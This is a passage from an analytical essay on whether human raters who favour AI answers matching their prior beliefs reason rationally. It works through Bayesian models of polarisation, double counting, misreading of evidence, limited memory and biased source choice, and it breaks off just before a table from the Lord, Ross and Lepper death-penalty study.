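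Henderson and Gebharter give a numerical version in which Alice and Bob want to know whether a patient has a particular disease. The probability of a positive test is 90% if the patient has both the disease and high blood sugar, 80% if the patient has neither, 30% with only high blood sugar, and 10% with only the disease. Alice starts out 80% confident that the patient has the disease and 80% confident that the patient has high blood sugar. A positive test raises her confidence in the disease to 88%. Bob starts at 20% for each, and the same test lowers his confidence in the disease to 8%. They agree completely about how the test works, but Alice thinks the patient probably has both conditions, and Bob thinks the patient has neither.

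Jern and colleagues work out when this can happen. They assume that both judges accept the same network and the same probabilities for how each factor affects the others, and differ only in their starting beliefs. They examine the possible networks containing a claim, some data and one further factor. If every influence on the data passes through the claim, the data must make both judges more confident or both less confident. If some factor affects the data by a route that bypasses the claim, as blood sugar does, one judge can become more confident while the other becomes less confident. In such networks, the judges' beliefs can also move closer together, with the believer becoming less sure and the doubter more sure. So a critic who accepts that opposed judges can rationally converge in this way has to accept that they can sometimes rationally diverge.

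Divergence does not require carefully chosen probabilities. Jern and colleagues assigned random probabilities to the networks that permit it, 20,000 times for each setting, and it occurred in 5% to 12% of trials.

A source's reliability affects its report without passing through the claim, so the truth-and-reliability network is one of those in which judges' beliefs about the claim can diverge. Henderson and Gebharter show that this divergence takes more than one report here. They use Bovens and Hartmann's model, where no source is worse than chance, so a supporting report raises every judge's belief in the claim and a denial lowers it. A single report can still make the judges' trust in the source diverge, because a believer takes support as a sign of reliability and a doubter may take it as a sign of unreliability.

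Beliefs in the claim can also diverge when two reports conflict. Suppose the first source supports a claim and the second denies it. Alice gives the claim 75% and trusts the first source at 60% and the second at 40%. Bob gives the claim 25% and trusts the first source at 40% and the second at 60%. With Henderson and Gebharter's figures, which have an unreliable source supporting any claim 40% of the time, Alice rises to about 87% and Bob falls to about 20%. If they swapped starting beliefs but not levels of trust, the same reports would bring them closer together, with Alice at about 43% and Bob at about 70%. In this model, judges' beliefs can diverge only if they trust the sources differently, and that difference can be enough even when they start with the same belief in the claim.

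People may come to trust different sources because of earlier disagreements. Suppose Alice gives a claim 80% and Bob gives it 20%, and both use the reliability figures from the table of 1,000 cases. One source supports the claim and another denies it. The reports cancel out, so neither judge's belief in the claim changes, but Alice now trusts the first source more and Bob the second. Suppose the first source then supports a new claim and the second denies it. If Alice and Bob both start at 50%, Alice moves to about 54% and Bob to about 46%. They now disagree about a claim they had agreed on, though neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

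Jern and colleagues tested whether people's beliefs diverge when they should. They showed 417 people on Mechanical Turk a chart of how often patients with certain symptoms had each of four diseases, which were grouped into two classes. Participants judged which class the patient's disease belonged to, saw two contradictory test results, and judged again. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease and the other to a rare disease in the other class. Under Bayes' rule, participants should have treated the rare result as a likely error and become more certain. In a second condition, the results should have made participants less certain, and in a control condition the two results should have cancelled out.

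In the condition where people should have become more certain, 43% did so when the researchers also asked them which test was more likely to be accurate, compared with 22% without that question. Without it, the most common response was to become less certain, which was wrong. In the condition where people should have become less certain, 63% did so with the question and 52% without it. The researchers call this qualified support, since starting beliefs shifted responses in the right direction but many people still responded wrongly. They add that a rational judge who treats an unlikely result as an error keeps some probability that it was accurate. Someone who discards it entirely will become overconfident.

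### Agreement as a guide to the better answer

The two answers in the shaving example give the rater conflicting reports. Suppose they come from different writers, each with an even chance of being reliable. As before, reliable writers are right 75% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. The reports cancel out, so the rater still gives the claim a 70% probability. But the rater should now think there is a 52% chance that the writer who agreed with them is reliable, and about a 41% chance that the other writer is.

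So Koehler's argument gives the rater a reason to think better of the person who said that shaving thickens hair, but no further reason to believe the claim. This difference in trust can reasonably affect the label if the developer asks which answer is better overall, but not if the developer asks which is correct.

The difference disappears if both answers come from the same model. The rater then sees one source contradict itself, and trust in it falls from 50% to about 43% whatever the rater believes about shaving. Agreement with the rater can't be evidence that one answer has a better source, though it might still suggest that the model was more careful on one attempt.

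The inference also misleads when the rater's belief is wrong. By the same figures, a writer who supports a false claim has a one in three chance of being reliable, and a writer who denies it has a 60% chance. The shaving rater has these the wrong way round. If they carry the mistake over to other questions, they will give too much weight to the writer who shares their error.

All of these calculations assume that a report depends only on the truth and the source's reliability. But a source that knows what the judge believes can earn the judge's trust by repeating those beliefs, as the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro showed in a model of news outlets.

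## The case that favouring agreement is a reasoning error

A judge can reason badly from agreement even when the source is honest and knows nothing of the judge's views. The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper made the critics' central point in 1979, after an experiment in which students for and against the death penalty each preferred the studies that supported their own view. They thought any organism must interpret new evidence in light of its existing beliefs. But in a passage that Pilgrim and colleagues quote, they objected to using evidence interpreted in this way "to bolster the very theory or belief that initially 'justified' the processing bias".

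This mistake is *double counting*, in which the judge uses a prior to discount evidence and then uses the discounted evidence to support the same prior. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) gives the example of a teacher marking an exam. If an answer is unclear, the teacher can reasonably let what they know of the student affect the mark. But if a student's good reputation gets them a higher mark than a classmate for a comparable answer, the teacher shouldn't then treat that mark as new evidence that the student is better.

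Rabin and Schrag also retell Karl Popper's story about the psychologist Alfred Adler. In 1919, Popper described a child to Adler, who explained the case by his theory of inferiority feelings without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that his experience was now presumably "thousand-and-one-fold". He suspected that Adler had interpreted each earlier case in the light of the ones before it and then counted it as further confirmation.

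### What the second use of a belief adds

In the previous section's example, exact updating on one denial lowered the judge's belief from 80% to 71% and their trust in the source from 50% to 41%.

A judge who double counts works out the 41% correctly, then goes back to the original 80% and weighs the denial again as if the source had been that doubtful from the start. Such a source is right about 60.3% of the time, compared with the 62.5% the judge first expected. The odds on the claim fall from 4 to 4 × 0.397/0.603 = 2.63, or a probability of 72.5%. The judge's belief has dropped 7.5 points, when it should have dropped 9.4.

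An error of two points is easy to overlook, but it accumulates. Suppose the judge hears several denials, each from a new source that they initially trust at 50%. With new sources, the exact judge has no earlier trust in the source to keep track of, so any difference between the rows comes from double counting alone:

| Denials heard | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact judge | 80% | 71% | 59% | 46% | 34% |
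| Double counter | 80% | 72% | 63% | 51% | 39% |

After three denials, the exact judge thinks the claim is probably false, while the double counter still leans towards it. As raters, they would now record opposite labels. The gap between them is widest at about this point, because a double counter who leans against the claim accepts denials too readily.

When the evidence is mixed, there is no such limit. Suppose the judge hears five supporting reports and five denials, alternating and all from new sources. The exact judge starts and finishes at 80%. The double counter who starts at 80% finishes at about 92%, and one who starts at 20% and hears the same ten reports finishes at about 9%. These two double counters move apart even though they began with the same trust in every source, whereas the exact judges in the previous section, using the same network, could move apart on a claim only if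 they trusted the sources differently.

Double counting does much less damage in a single comparison. In the shaving example, the noisy rater picks the false answer in 64.6% of comparisons. If the 65% check comes from a source that the rater trusts at 60%, double counting raises this to about 65.8%. The critics therefore object less to any one label than to the beliefs a rater holds after years of judging evidence this way.

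### Misreading contrary evidence

Rabin and Schrag study a more serious error. A person starts with no view on which of two hypotheses is true, then receives a series of signals, each of which points to the truth with probability q. Once the person leans towards one hypothesis, they misread each contrary signal as supporting it with probability m. They always read supporting signals correctly, and they apply Bayes' rule perfectly to what they think they saw, unaware that they misread anything. (The letters differ from the paper's, so that q keeps its earlier meaning as the reliability of a check.)

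Suppose q = 0.75 and m = 0.5, and the person perceives three signals for a hypothesis and then two against it. They count a net lead of one and conclude that the hypothesis is 75% likely. An observer who knows about the misreading would put it at only 40%. The first signal is genuine, since the person had no view yet when it arrived, but the next two may have been contrary signals that they misread. The two signals against must be genuine, because the person never misreads a supporting signal as a contrary one.

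The order of the signals can reverse the error. If the two contrary signals come first and the three favourable ones afterwards, the person again ends at 75%, but the observer would now say 87%. Someone who has recently changed their mind had to overcome their earlier bias and may have missed some of the evidence for their new view. Rabin and Schrag prove that when the observer knows how many signals the person perceived on each side but not their order, people are overconfident on average, because they have usually held their current belief for most of the time.

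More evidence doesn't always help. When the person's belief is false, the chance that the next signal seems to support it is

(1 − q) + mq

The first term covers misleading signals, and the second covers correct signals that the person misreads. If the sum exceeds one half, which happens when m > 1 − 1/(2q), false beliefs tend to grow stronger as evidence arrives. At q = 0.75, the threshold for m is one third. With m = 0.5 and the same q, someone who starts with no opinion has a 13% chance of becoming permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis.

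The threshold falls as the evidence gets weaker, and is only 23% for the 65% check from the shaving example. Suppose a rater starts 70% sure of a false claim and makes an unlimited number of such checks. By the same method, the rater has about a 12% chance of ending up certain of the claim if they misread a quarter of the contrary checks, and about an 80% chance if they misread half. A rater who misread none would eventually find the truth. Rabin and Schrag prove that as signals approach a coin toss, even slight misreading makes a false initial belief almost permanent, though they doubt that people pay attention to feedback that weak.

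Misreading also affects single labels much more than double counting does. If the noisy rater in the shaving example misreads half of the adverse checks, they pick the false answer in about 73% of comparisons, up from 64.6%.

Rabin and Schrag assume the misreading and work out its consequences, so their model can't show how often people misread evidence. Even in the model, the favoured hypothesis is right more often than not. They also distinguish the error from inattention. Someone who ignores all new evidence once they feel sure may only be saving effort, but someone who overlooks only the contrary evidence ends up with much the same distortions as someone who misreads it.

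### Discounting unwelcome evidence

Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions about Perceptual Bias*, model a voter estimating how corrupt a politician is. Each report gives a score, where zero is neutral and a positive score suggests corruption. A Bayesian voter averages these scores with their initial estimate, giving more weight to more precise reports. A biased supporter does the same but first multiplies every unfavourable score by a number α smaller than 1.

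Suppose α is 0.5, the politician's true score is zero, and reports scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. The supporter halves the unfavourable reports and leaves the favourable ones alone, so their estimate settles at about −0.2. As reports accumulate, they become increasingly sure that a politician with an average record is cleaner than average. Baker's blood-pressure simulation went wrong in a similar way, but the discount there depended on what the person already believed, whereas here it depends on which party they support.

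Gerber and Green don't think this happens much in practice. Between 1953 and 1988, presidents' approval ratings among Democrats and among Republicans rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77 between their yearly changes. They also tested whether partisans reacted less than independents to news unfavourable to their side. The estimated shortfall was small for Democrats and almost zero for Republicans, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. But with only 29 yearly changes, the test could easily have missed a modest shortfall.

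They also point out that many people accused of bias have only called a piece of evidence unconvincing, which a Bayesian may also do, as with the report of a polar bear in section 2. The accusation is justified only if the evidence doesn't change the accused person's belief at all.

### Whether closer scrutiny supplies real reasons

So far the discount has come from the belief itself, but people also find fault with unwelcome evidence by examining it more closely. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, distinguishes this closer scrutiny from dogmatism. The dogmatist reasons that if capital punishment deters murder, any contrary evidence must be misleading, and that it is sensible to ignore misleading evidence. Gilbert Harman showed that this reasoning fails because the belief may justify expecting contrary evidence to mislead, but may no longer be justified once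 such evidence arrives.

Kelly adds that a dogmatist's opinion depends on the order in which they receive the evidence. If two equally reliable experts disagree, the dogmatist will side with whichever one they consulted first, even if they did so only because that expert's office was nearer. Most philosophers and statisticians think the order of the evidence should not affect what it is reasonable to believe. The beliefs of Rabin and Schrag's misreader also depend on this order.

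According to Kelly, however, people in the relevant experiments are not dogmatists, because they pay more attention to contrary evidence. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, produced more refutations of them and judged them weaker. Searching an argument for flaws makes you more likely to find any that are there, and a flaw you find is a real reason to discount the argument, even if you would not have looked for it in an argument you agreed with. On this account, the prior determines where the judge looks, and what the judge finds there determines how much the evidence counts, so the prior is not used twice.

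The obvious objection is that judges should allow for having read one side more closely. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of studies have a serious flaw. A sound study reaches the right conclusion 75% of the time and a flawed one 50%. A close reading finds three quarters of the flaws, and a quick reading finds one quarter. Someone who thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true reads ten supporting studies quickly and ten opposing ones closely. On average, they will find a flaw in one supporting study and three opposing ones.

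If the reader treats all the remaining studies as sound, they count nine studies against seven, and their belief rises from 80% to about 97%. But a supporting study that passes a quick reading still has a one in three chance of a hidden flaw, while an opposing study that passes a close reading has a one in seven chance. Each supporting study should therefore multiply the odds by only 2, and each opposing study should divide them by 2.5. The reader then ends at about 77%, close to where they started.

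Kelly is right that the reader should discard the three opposing studies in which they found flaws. The reader's mistake is giving full credit to studies they agree with but barely read.

Emily McWilliams makes a stronger objection, which Westfall rejects in *Polarization is Epistemically Innocuous*. She argues that a flaw you would have found with more thought, and missed only because you had no motive to look, is still part of your evidence. Westfall replies that by this standard nobody who had overlooked a subtle flaw could be justified, and that people with limited time need a more forgiving one. He would require only some minimum level of scrutiny for agreeable evidence. The correction above is still needed despite his reply, since readers can make it without knowing what the hidden flaws are, as long as they remember how carefully they read each study. A rater who spends two minutes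 searching one answer for mistakes and ten seconds skimming the other has the same reason to trust the skimmed answer less.

### Opinions that move in a known direction

The critics also argue from what judges can predict about their own beliefs. An exact judge's belief before hearing a report equals the average of the beliefs they might hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each one is. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, calls this requirement Reflection, and mathematicians call it the martingale property. If you expect better-informed reasoning to make you more confident of something, you already have a reason to be more confident.

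A judge who double counts breaks this requirement. In the example, such a judge would move from 80% to 87.7% after support and to 72.5% after a denial. Weighted by the chance of each report, these average about 81.3%, so before hearing the report, the judge can already expect to become more confident.

The judges in the previous section who rationally moved apart did not break this rule. Although an outsider who had already seen the reports could have predicted that the judges would diverge, the judges themselves could not, because the opposite reports would have pushed them the other way.

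Dorst argues that people can often predict how their opinions will change. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no view on whether philosophers were right to distinguish analytic truths (true by meaning alone) from synthetic ones. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard rejected it, so he could expect to accept it if he went to Oxford, even though choosing Oxford gave him no evidence about it. Similarly, you can expect to become more worried about a new pain if you spend an hour looking up its possible causes. If standard Bayesian theory is the right standard, people who can predict their opinions in this way must be making a mistake.

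This argument doesn't apply to the rater's label. In the shaving example, the most accurate rater will pick the belief-consistent answer whatever the 65% check shows, so anyone who knows the rater's belief can predict the label with certainty. But before the check, the rater expects to end up with a belief of 81.25% with probability 0.56 or 55.7% with probability 0.44, which averages to the prior of 70%. Labels can therefore be predictable even when the rater updates perfectly, so developers can't show that a rater is biased just by predicting the labels.

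### When the evidence is ambiguous

Dorst accepts that people's opinions often move predictably but denies that this makes them irrational. He rejects the standard theory because it implies that rational people can never be unsure whether they have reasoned correctly. He argues that some evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that even a rational person should be unsure how to respond to it.

Dorst's example is a word puzzle in which you have to decide whether any word fits a string of letters with gaps. If you find a word, you know that one exists. If you don't, you may have missed one, so Dorst thinks you should stay fairly close to your starting belief.

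Suppose half of the strings have a solution, and a search finds it half of the time when there is one. After a failed search, a perfect Bayesian would put the chance of a solution at one in three. Someone who found the failure hard to interpret might drop only to 45%. Their average belief across successful and failed searches would be about 59%, so they could predict that searching would, on average, make them more confident. They would still do better to search than to stay at 50%, because their average squared penalty (section 2) would be 0.177 instead of 0.25. The perfect Bayesian would average 0.167. Dorst proves more generally that an update can be expected to make a person more accurate and still push their opinion in a predictable direction.

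Over many claims, the small average rises add up to a confident belief that the person would have rejected at the start. Dorst thinks confirmation bias can work like this when existing beliefs make it easier to spot flaws in opposing arguments than in supporting ones. In MIT's *How do reasonable people disagree?* he adds that it makes sense to scrutinise surprising information more closely.

Westfall doubts that Dorst's model fits this kind of scrutiny, because it requires the evidence for a person's existing view to be clear and the evidence against it to be ambiguous. He says that finding a flaw is clear evidence against a study, while finding none is only ambiguous evidence for it, which seems to him the wrong way round. But the direction depends on which studies the person examines. If they examine mainly unwelcome ones, finding a flaw is clear evidence for their own side and finding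 none is ambiguous evidence for the other, as the model requires.

The harder question for Dorst is whether people can learn how to interpret a failed search. Someone who solved hundreds of puzzles and saw the answers would learn that a failed search leaves a one in three chance of a solution, and would have no excuse for staying at 45%. Raters who never learn whether the answers they chose were true therefore have a better claim to Dorst's defence than people who get regular feedback, such as weather forecasters.

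### Believing and wanting

Everything so far concerns judges who favour what they already believe, which is different from motivated reasoning. Gerber and Green describe a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda that distinguishes the two. She chose coffee drinkers and non-drinkers who had similar opinions about how harmful coffee is, then showed them scientific evidence that it was bad for women's health. The women who drank coffee were less convinced by it.

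Since the two groups began with similar opinions, those opinions can't explain the difference. Suppose two raters, one of whom drinks coffee, each give a 50% chance to a claim linking coffee to illness, and a check that is right 65% of the time supports the claim. Both should move to 65%. If the coffee drinker stops at 57%, something other than her starting estimate is responsible. She might want to go on drinking coffee, or she might have read more about the subject and so held the same opinion more firmly. To rule out the second explanation, a researcher would have to match people on how sure they were and how far they trusted the source, as well as on what they believed.

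Motives may matter most where beliefs are part of people's identity. The experiments in *When Beliefs Yield* suggest that people resist opposing arguments partly to protect that identity. Flynn, Nyhan and Reifler, in *The Nature and Origins of Misperceptions*, argue that false beliefs about politics typically come from reasoning towards a preferred conclusion. Raters are therefore likely to be at greater risk of reasoning this way about immigration than about shaving.

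Under the noisy Bayesian model, a rater can rationally favour an answer that matches their prior belief, as long as they count that belief only once. The model doesn't justify motivated reasoning, because the calculation doesn't include what the rater wants. A rater's preferences can still legitimately affect a label when one mistake would be worse than the other, as with the medicine in section 2. Two raters who agree on all the facts may also disagree about which of two policies is better, because they care about different outcomes.

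The model also takes the prior as given. A rater who hears ten evenly balanced reports and double counts them may start the next comparison 92% sure of a claim when they should be 80% sure. Even if they then apply Bayes' rule correctly, their label will reflect the earlier mistake. The same is true of a rater whose 70% confidence came from wishful thinking. The accuracy argument depends on beliefs held at 70% being right 70% of the time, and both errors raise confidence without making the beliefs more likely to be true.

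## The case that it is a reasonable shortcut for a limited mind

The critics compare a judge with someone who updates every belief exactly and never forgets how one belief depends on another. Nobody can do that for everything they believe. Some researchers therefore agree with the critics that people depart from exact Bayesian updating, but think that a mind with limited memory has to approximate it, and that a sensible approximation produces much of what looks like confirmation bias.

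### Forgetting how two beliefs depend on each other

Pilgrim and colleagues develop this position in a model called BIASR (Bayesian updating with an Independence Approximation and Source Reliability). When a report arrives, the judge updates their belief in the claim and their trust in the source together, as the exact judge in section 3 does. Before the next report, the judge keeps the two updated values but forgets how they depend on each other.

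Take the judge who gives a claim 80%, trusts a source at 50%, and hears it deny the claim. Belief falls to 71% and trust to 41%, the same as for the exact judge. But the exact judge also remembers that there is an 18% chance that the claim is false and the source reliable. The forgetful judge treats the two questions as unrelated, multiplies 29% by 41%, and gets 12%. When the source denies the claim again, the forgetful judge gives too little weight to the possibility that it was right all along:

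| Denials heard from one source | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief, exact judge | 80% | 71% | 61% | 51% | 41% |
| Belief, forgetful judge | 80% | 71% | 61% | 52% | 44% |
| Trust, exact judge | 50% | 41% | 39% | 44% | 52% |
| Trust, forgetful judge | 50% | 41% | 36% | 33% | 32% |

The exact judge starts to trust the source again at the third denial, but the forgetful judge does so only at the fifth. Their beliefs in the claim differ much less, by about three points after four denials.

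The forgetful judge also becomes too confident when the source agrees with them. After three supporting reports, the exact judge is 94% sure of the claim and the forgetful judge 96%. The forgetful judge trusts an agreeing source slightly less than the exact judge does (72% against 73% after three reports), which Pilgrim and colleagues had not expected.

### Why a mind might have to forget

An exact judge needs a probability for every combination of answers to the questions they are unsure about. Two yes/no questions have four combinations, ten have 1,024, and three hundred have about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Someone who treats the 300 questions as independent needs only 600 numbers, two for each. Pilgrim and colleagues think it would be just as unrealistic for the judge to remember every report they had ever heard and redo the whole calculation each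 time. Computer scientists often treat beliefs as independent for the same reason. If you must do so, keeping the overall probability of each belief loses the least information, by the usual measure.

This argument shows that people must forget most of the connections between their beliefs, but it doesn't show which ones. Someone who sorted the 300 questions into groups of ten and remembered every connection within each group would need about 31,000 numbers. Remembering how one claim and one source are connected takes four numbers, the same as remembering the two beliefs separately, if both are counted the same way. So a judge could easily remember the connection that matters most here.

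Pilgrim and colleagues accept that people probably remember some connections. As evidence that people lose the connection between a belief and their trust in its source, they cite research on source confusion, in which people remember a claim but misremember where they heard it. Someone who no longer knows who told them about shaving can't revise the belief when that person turns out to be unreliable. Brody and colleagues find the approach interesting but suspect that people treat belief and trust as independent only in some situations.

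### Five biases from one approximation

Pilgrim and colleagues simulated all five forms of confirmation bias from section 1 with the reliability figures used above. They compared the forgetful judge with the exact one and with a simpler judge whose trust never changes. Working through their rules for three reports from each source gives these results:

| Form of bias | What the judge hears | Exact judge | Forgetful judge |
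|---|---|---|---|
| Biased evaluation | Three supporting reports or three denials | Trust of 73% or 44% | Trust of 72% or 33% |
| Biased assimilation | Three supporting reports or three denials | Belief of 94% or 51% | Belief of 96% or 52% |
| Attitude polarisation | Three denials, then three supporting reports from a new source | 80% and 20% both unchanged | 80% becomes 84%, 20% becomes 12% |
| Belief perseverance | From 50%, three supporting reports, then three denials from a new source | Back to 50% | 58% |

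The polarisation result is the most important. The two forgetful judges start with the same trust in both sources, yet each becomes more extreme after the same six reports. Exact judges who started with the same trust would not move apart on the claim.

Pilgrim and colleagues assume that people choose to consult the source they expect to learn most from. A trusted source's reports change beliefs more, so they look more informative. The exact judge comes to slightly prefer the source that agrees with its prior beliefs, and the forgetful judge strongly prefers it.

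Pilgrim and colleagues chose their figures to show the effects as clearly as possible, but they report the same behaviour under a wide range of settings. The size of the effect depends on the settings. If reliable sources are right 90% of the time instead of 75%, the six reports in the polarisation example leave the two judges at 87% and 3%.

If forgetting causes these biases, people should show less bias when they consider all the evidence together. Pilgrim and colleagues found two earlier experiments that made this comparison. In one, Redlawsk (2002) gave people information about the candidates in a simulated presidential election. When people read it without special instructions, bad news about their favourite candidate made them like that candidate more. When they expected a memory test and expected to have to justify their choice, it made them like the candidate less. To reproduce the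 increase in liking, Pilgrim and colleagues had to assume that unreliable sources are wrong more often than right. Redlawsk attributes the difference between the groups to the second group trying harder to be accurate. His instructions changed both motivation and memory, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference.

Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) asked people to choose between two restaurants. Participants tended to prefer the restaurant whose best feature came first when they read about the features one at a time, but showed no significant preference when they saw the features together on a page. This comparison is cleaner, but the result also fits the researchers' own explanation, in which an early preference distorts how people read what comes later.

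### Ignoring weak evidence

A limited mind can also save effort by ignoring evidence that hardly matters. Compte (2023), in *Belief formation and the persistence of biased beliefs*, models a person who notices which theory each piece of evidence favours but not how strongly. The person keeps a running score, which goes up one for evidence on one side and down one for evidence on the other, and can't go beyond fixed limits such as +2 and −2. Their final odds are

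prior odds × d^score

where d is how much they let the score influence them.

Very weak evidence is almost as likely to push the score the wrong way as the right way, so it mostly adds noise. Compte calls a problem regular if the evidence a person registers tends to favour whichever theory is true. He proves that in every regular problem, the person makes better decisions by ignoring the weakest evidence. He also assumes that people can't adjust their habits to each new problem, so if most of the problems they face are regular, they do well to ignore weak evidence in every problem.

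The habit fails when one theory produces rare but strong evidence and the other produces frequent but weak evidence. Compte's example is the belief among some maternity nurses that more babies arrive at full moon. Suppose a ward averages ten births a day and has staff for twelve, and the theory is that a full moon raises births by 20%. A full-moon day with 13 births is 1.41 times as likely if the theory is true, and one with 20 births is 4.42 times as likely. The strongest evidence against the theory is a full-moon day with 12 or fewer births, which is only 1.31 times as likely if the theory is false. A nurse who ignores evidence weaker than 1.35 will count only the crowded full-moon days, so her score will rise to its limit whether or not the moon has any effect. If the limit is +2 and d is 3, she will go from 50% to 90%.

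A more sophisticated nurse would realise that, because she ignores weak evidence, she counts only evidence for the theory, whether or not the theory is true. She would conclude that her score is uninformative and stay at 50%. The two nurses differ only in whether they know what ignoring weak evidence does. Either could avoid the error by looking at a large batch of records at once, because many weak signs together make strong evidence. Compte shows that large enough batches make any problem regular.

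Compte's nurse would end up believing in the lunar effect even if she had begun with no opinion, because only the evidence for it is striking. The belief about shaving could have begun in a similar way. Stubble feels coarse the day after a shave, while no single day gives as strong an impression that nothing has changed. If so, the rater's 70% came from a habit that works well on most questions.

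### When leaning towards your own view is the best policy

Brody and colleagues argue that these behaviours can be explained without assuming a limited mind. They rely partly on the tenacious Bayesian from section 2, whose strong prior takes a long time to overturn. They add that the beliefs of two such people can move further apart for a while as they see the same noisy evidence. In their example there are five possible answers, and each person is 96% sure of a different wrong one.

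The result doesn't carry over to yes/no questions in the form that critics complain about. Two judges who agree on how strong a report is must move in the same direction, as in section 3, though the gap between them can still widen. For example, a report that is nine times as likely if a claim is false as if it is true takes one judge from 99% to 92% and another from 90% to 50%. Both have moved towards doubt, and neither has become more extreme. Judges who start at 80% and 20% can only move closer together.

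Brody and colleagues' main result concerns people who choose their evidence. Suppose you think there is a 70% chance that energy prices will rise, and you can read one newspaper before deciding whether to expect a rise. With the settings they use for their graphs, a neutral newspaper is right 69% of the time whether or not prices rise. This is too unreliable to change your decision, so you would still be wrong 30% of the time. The best available newspaper leans towards your view. It predicts a rise 96% of the time when one is coming and 68% of the time when one isn't.

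The leaning newspaper is useful because it sometimes disagrees with you. A prediction of no rise is about 7.6 times as likely if prices won't rise as if they will, so it should lower your belief in a rise from 70% to 23%. A prediction of a rise increases that belief to 77%. You end up wrong about 23% of the time instead of 30%. So the advice to read a newspaper that leans your way works only if you change your mind when it disagrees with you.

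Brody and colleagues derive this with the mathematics of quantum probability, which they use for observations that have no joint distribution. This means that no single table could give the probability of every combination of what the newspapers would print. But the calculation above uses only Bayes' rule and the accuracy of one newspaper at a time, so anyone with access to those newspapers would reach the same answer with ordinary probability. The check in section 2 that passed 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones also leaned towards the claim and still helped a rater who believed it, and it involves only ordinary probability. The quantum assumptions determine which newspapers are available, and with a different selection the best choice may not lean at all. If each newspaper were as accurate about rises as about non-rises, the best choice would be the most accurate one.

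They also claim two advantages for people who keep choosing the best source as their belief changes. Such a person needs to remember only the latest report and how many came before it, and their chance of error falls exponentially, while the error of someone who keeps using one fixed source falls very slowly. The first advantage would help a limited mind, and it also holds in ordinary probability if the reports are independent and the right sources exist. The second is smaller than it sounds, because both errors fall exponentially. In their example, the error of the person who chooses falls at about twice the rate of the other. The fixed source affirms a hypothesis 58% of the time if it is true and 47% if it is false. Starting from even odds, someone who uses only that source is wrong about 13% of the time after 100 reports and 1.3% after 400, compared with 8% and 0.2% for the person who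 chooses.

Even in this framework, the opposed source can be the better one. In one example, a reader who is 70% sure has only two newspapers to choose from. Reading the friendly one leads to an error 27% of the time, against 30% for the opposed one, but the opposed one provides almost twice as much information (0.057 against 0.031 on the framework's measure). The friendly newspaper is therefore the better choice for someone who has to decide today, but someone who will read more before deciding may do better to start with the opposed one.

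### A rater who judges one comparison at a time

A paid rater who moves on to a new question after each label has little to remember. If each claim comes up only once, the forgetful judge in the BIASR model would record exactly the same labels as the exact judge, because the forgetful judge still remembers how much to trust the source overall and needs nothing else from earlier comparisons. The forgetful judge can't revise an opinion of an earlier claim, but has already submitted that label. So if a rater discounts an unwelcome answer more than exact updating allows, limited memory doesn't explain it. An exception is a claim that keeps coming up, for instance if the same model asserts in several answers that shaving thickens hair.

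Limited memory is a better excuse for the beliefs that raters bring to the job, because people form those beliefs over years, from more sources than anyone could remember. But the forgetful judge who heard balanced evidence and ended at 58% was about eight points too confident, and in section 2 five points were enough to remove the advantage of trusting belief.

Raters are also short of time, and the shortcut is easier to defend as a way to save it. By the figures in section 2, the shaving rater loses no accuracy by skipping one check, and loses about four correct labels in every hundred by skipping two. Whether the time saved is worth those four labels depends on whose interests count. A rater paid by the comparison gains from working fast and loses little when a label is wrong, but the developer has to train on the wrong label.

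The developer also sets many of the raters' limits, including how much time they have, whether they can search, and whether they see related questions together. Grouping questions by topic would let raters weigh evidence in batches, as Compte recommends for the nurse, but they would have to treat repeated answers from one model as a single report.

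## Whether experiments can tell a rational judge from a biased one

The rater's defenders and critics both expect people to rate agreeable evidence more highly, so an experiment that finds only this preference can't decide between them. The size of the preference doesn't help much either. In section 3, a judge who was 80% sure of a claim put the chance that a source was reliable at 57% if it agreed and 41% if it disagreed, a gap of about 15 points. A judge following Bayes' rule would show a gap of 48 points, which looks like prejudice, if they were 95% sure of the claim and thought that half of all sources were reliable and right 95% of the time, while the other half were right 50% of the time. Unless the experimenter knows what the judge believed beforehand about the claim and its source, almost any gap will fit some rational judge.

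Measuring people's beliefs before and after they see evidence isn't enough to tell a rational judge from a biased one. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that the experimenter would also need to know how probable each person thought the evidence was if the claim were true and if it were false. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, considers people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. Under one natural model, each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person with no preferred conclusion who would hold the same beliefs after seeing any evidence.

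Suppose a coffee drinker's reading leaves her at even odds on whether coffee is harmless, and her wish to keep drinking it adds 0.85 to the log-odds, so that she believes the claim at 70%. A check that is right 65% of the time will move her to 81.25% if it supports the claim and 55.7% if it doesn't. These are the same figures as for the shaving rater, whose 70% came from childhood hearsay. However many checks the two make, their beliefs will match if the results do, so their responses to evidence can't show which of them is motivated. Little concludes that comparing how people with different parties or priors respond has no value as a test for motivated reasoning. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, similarly argue that the standard study designs often undermine the causal conclusions people draw from them.

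An experiment can better distinguish a rational judge from a biased one if it uses a situation where every Bayesian should respond in the same way, whatever their prior beliefs. Most of the classic experiments did not use such a situation.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, ran the best known of them. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong and consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The researchers varied which finding came first and which research method went with it. Students saw a study's result, then read its details along with criticisms of its method, and rated it on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020),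 in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reprint the average ratings:

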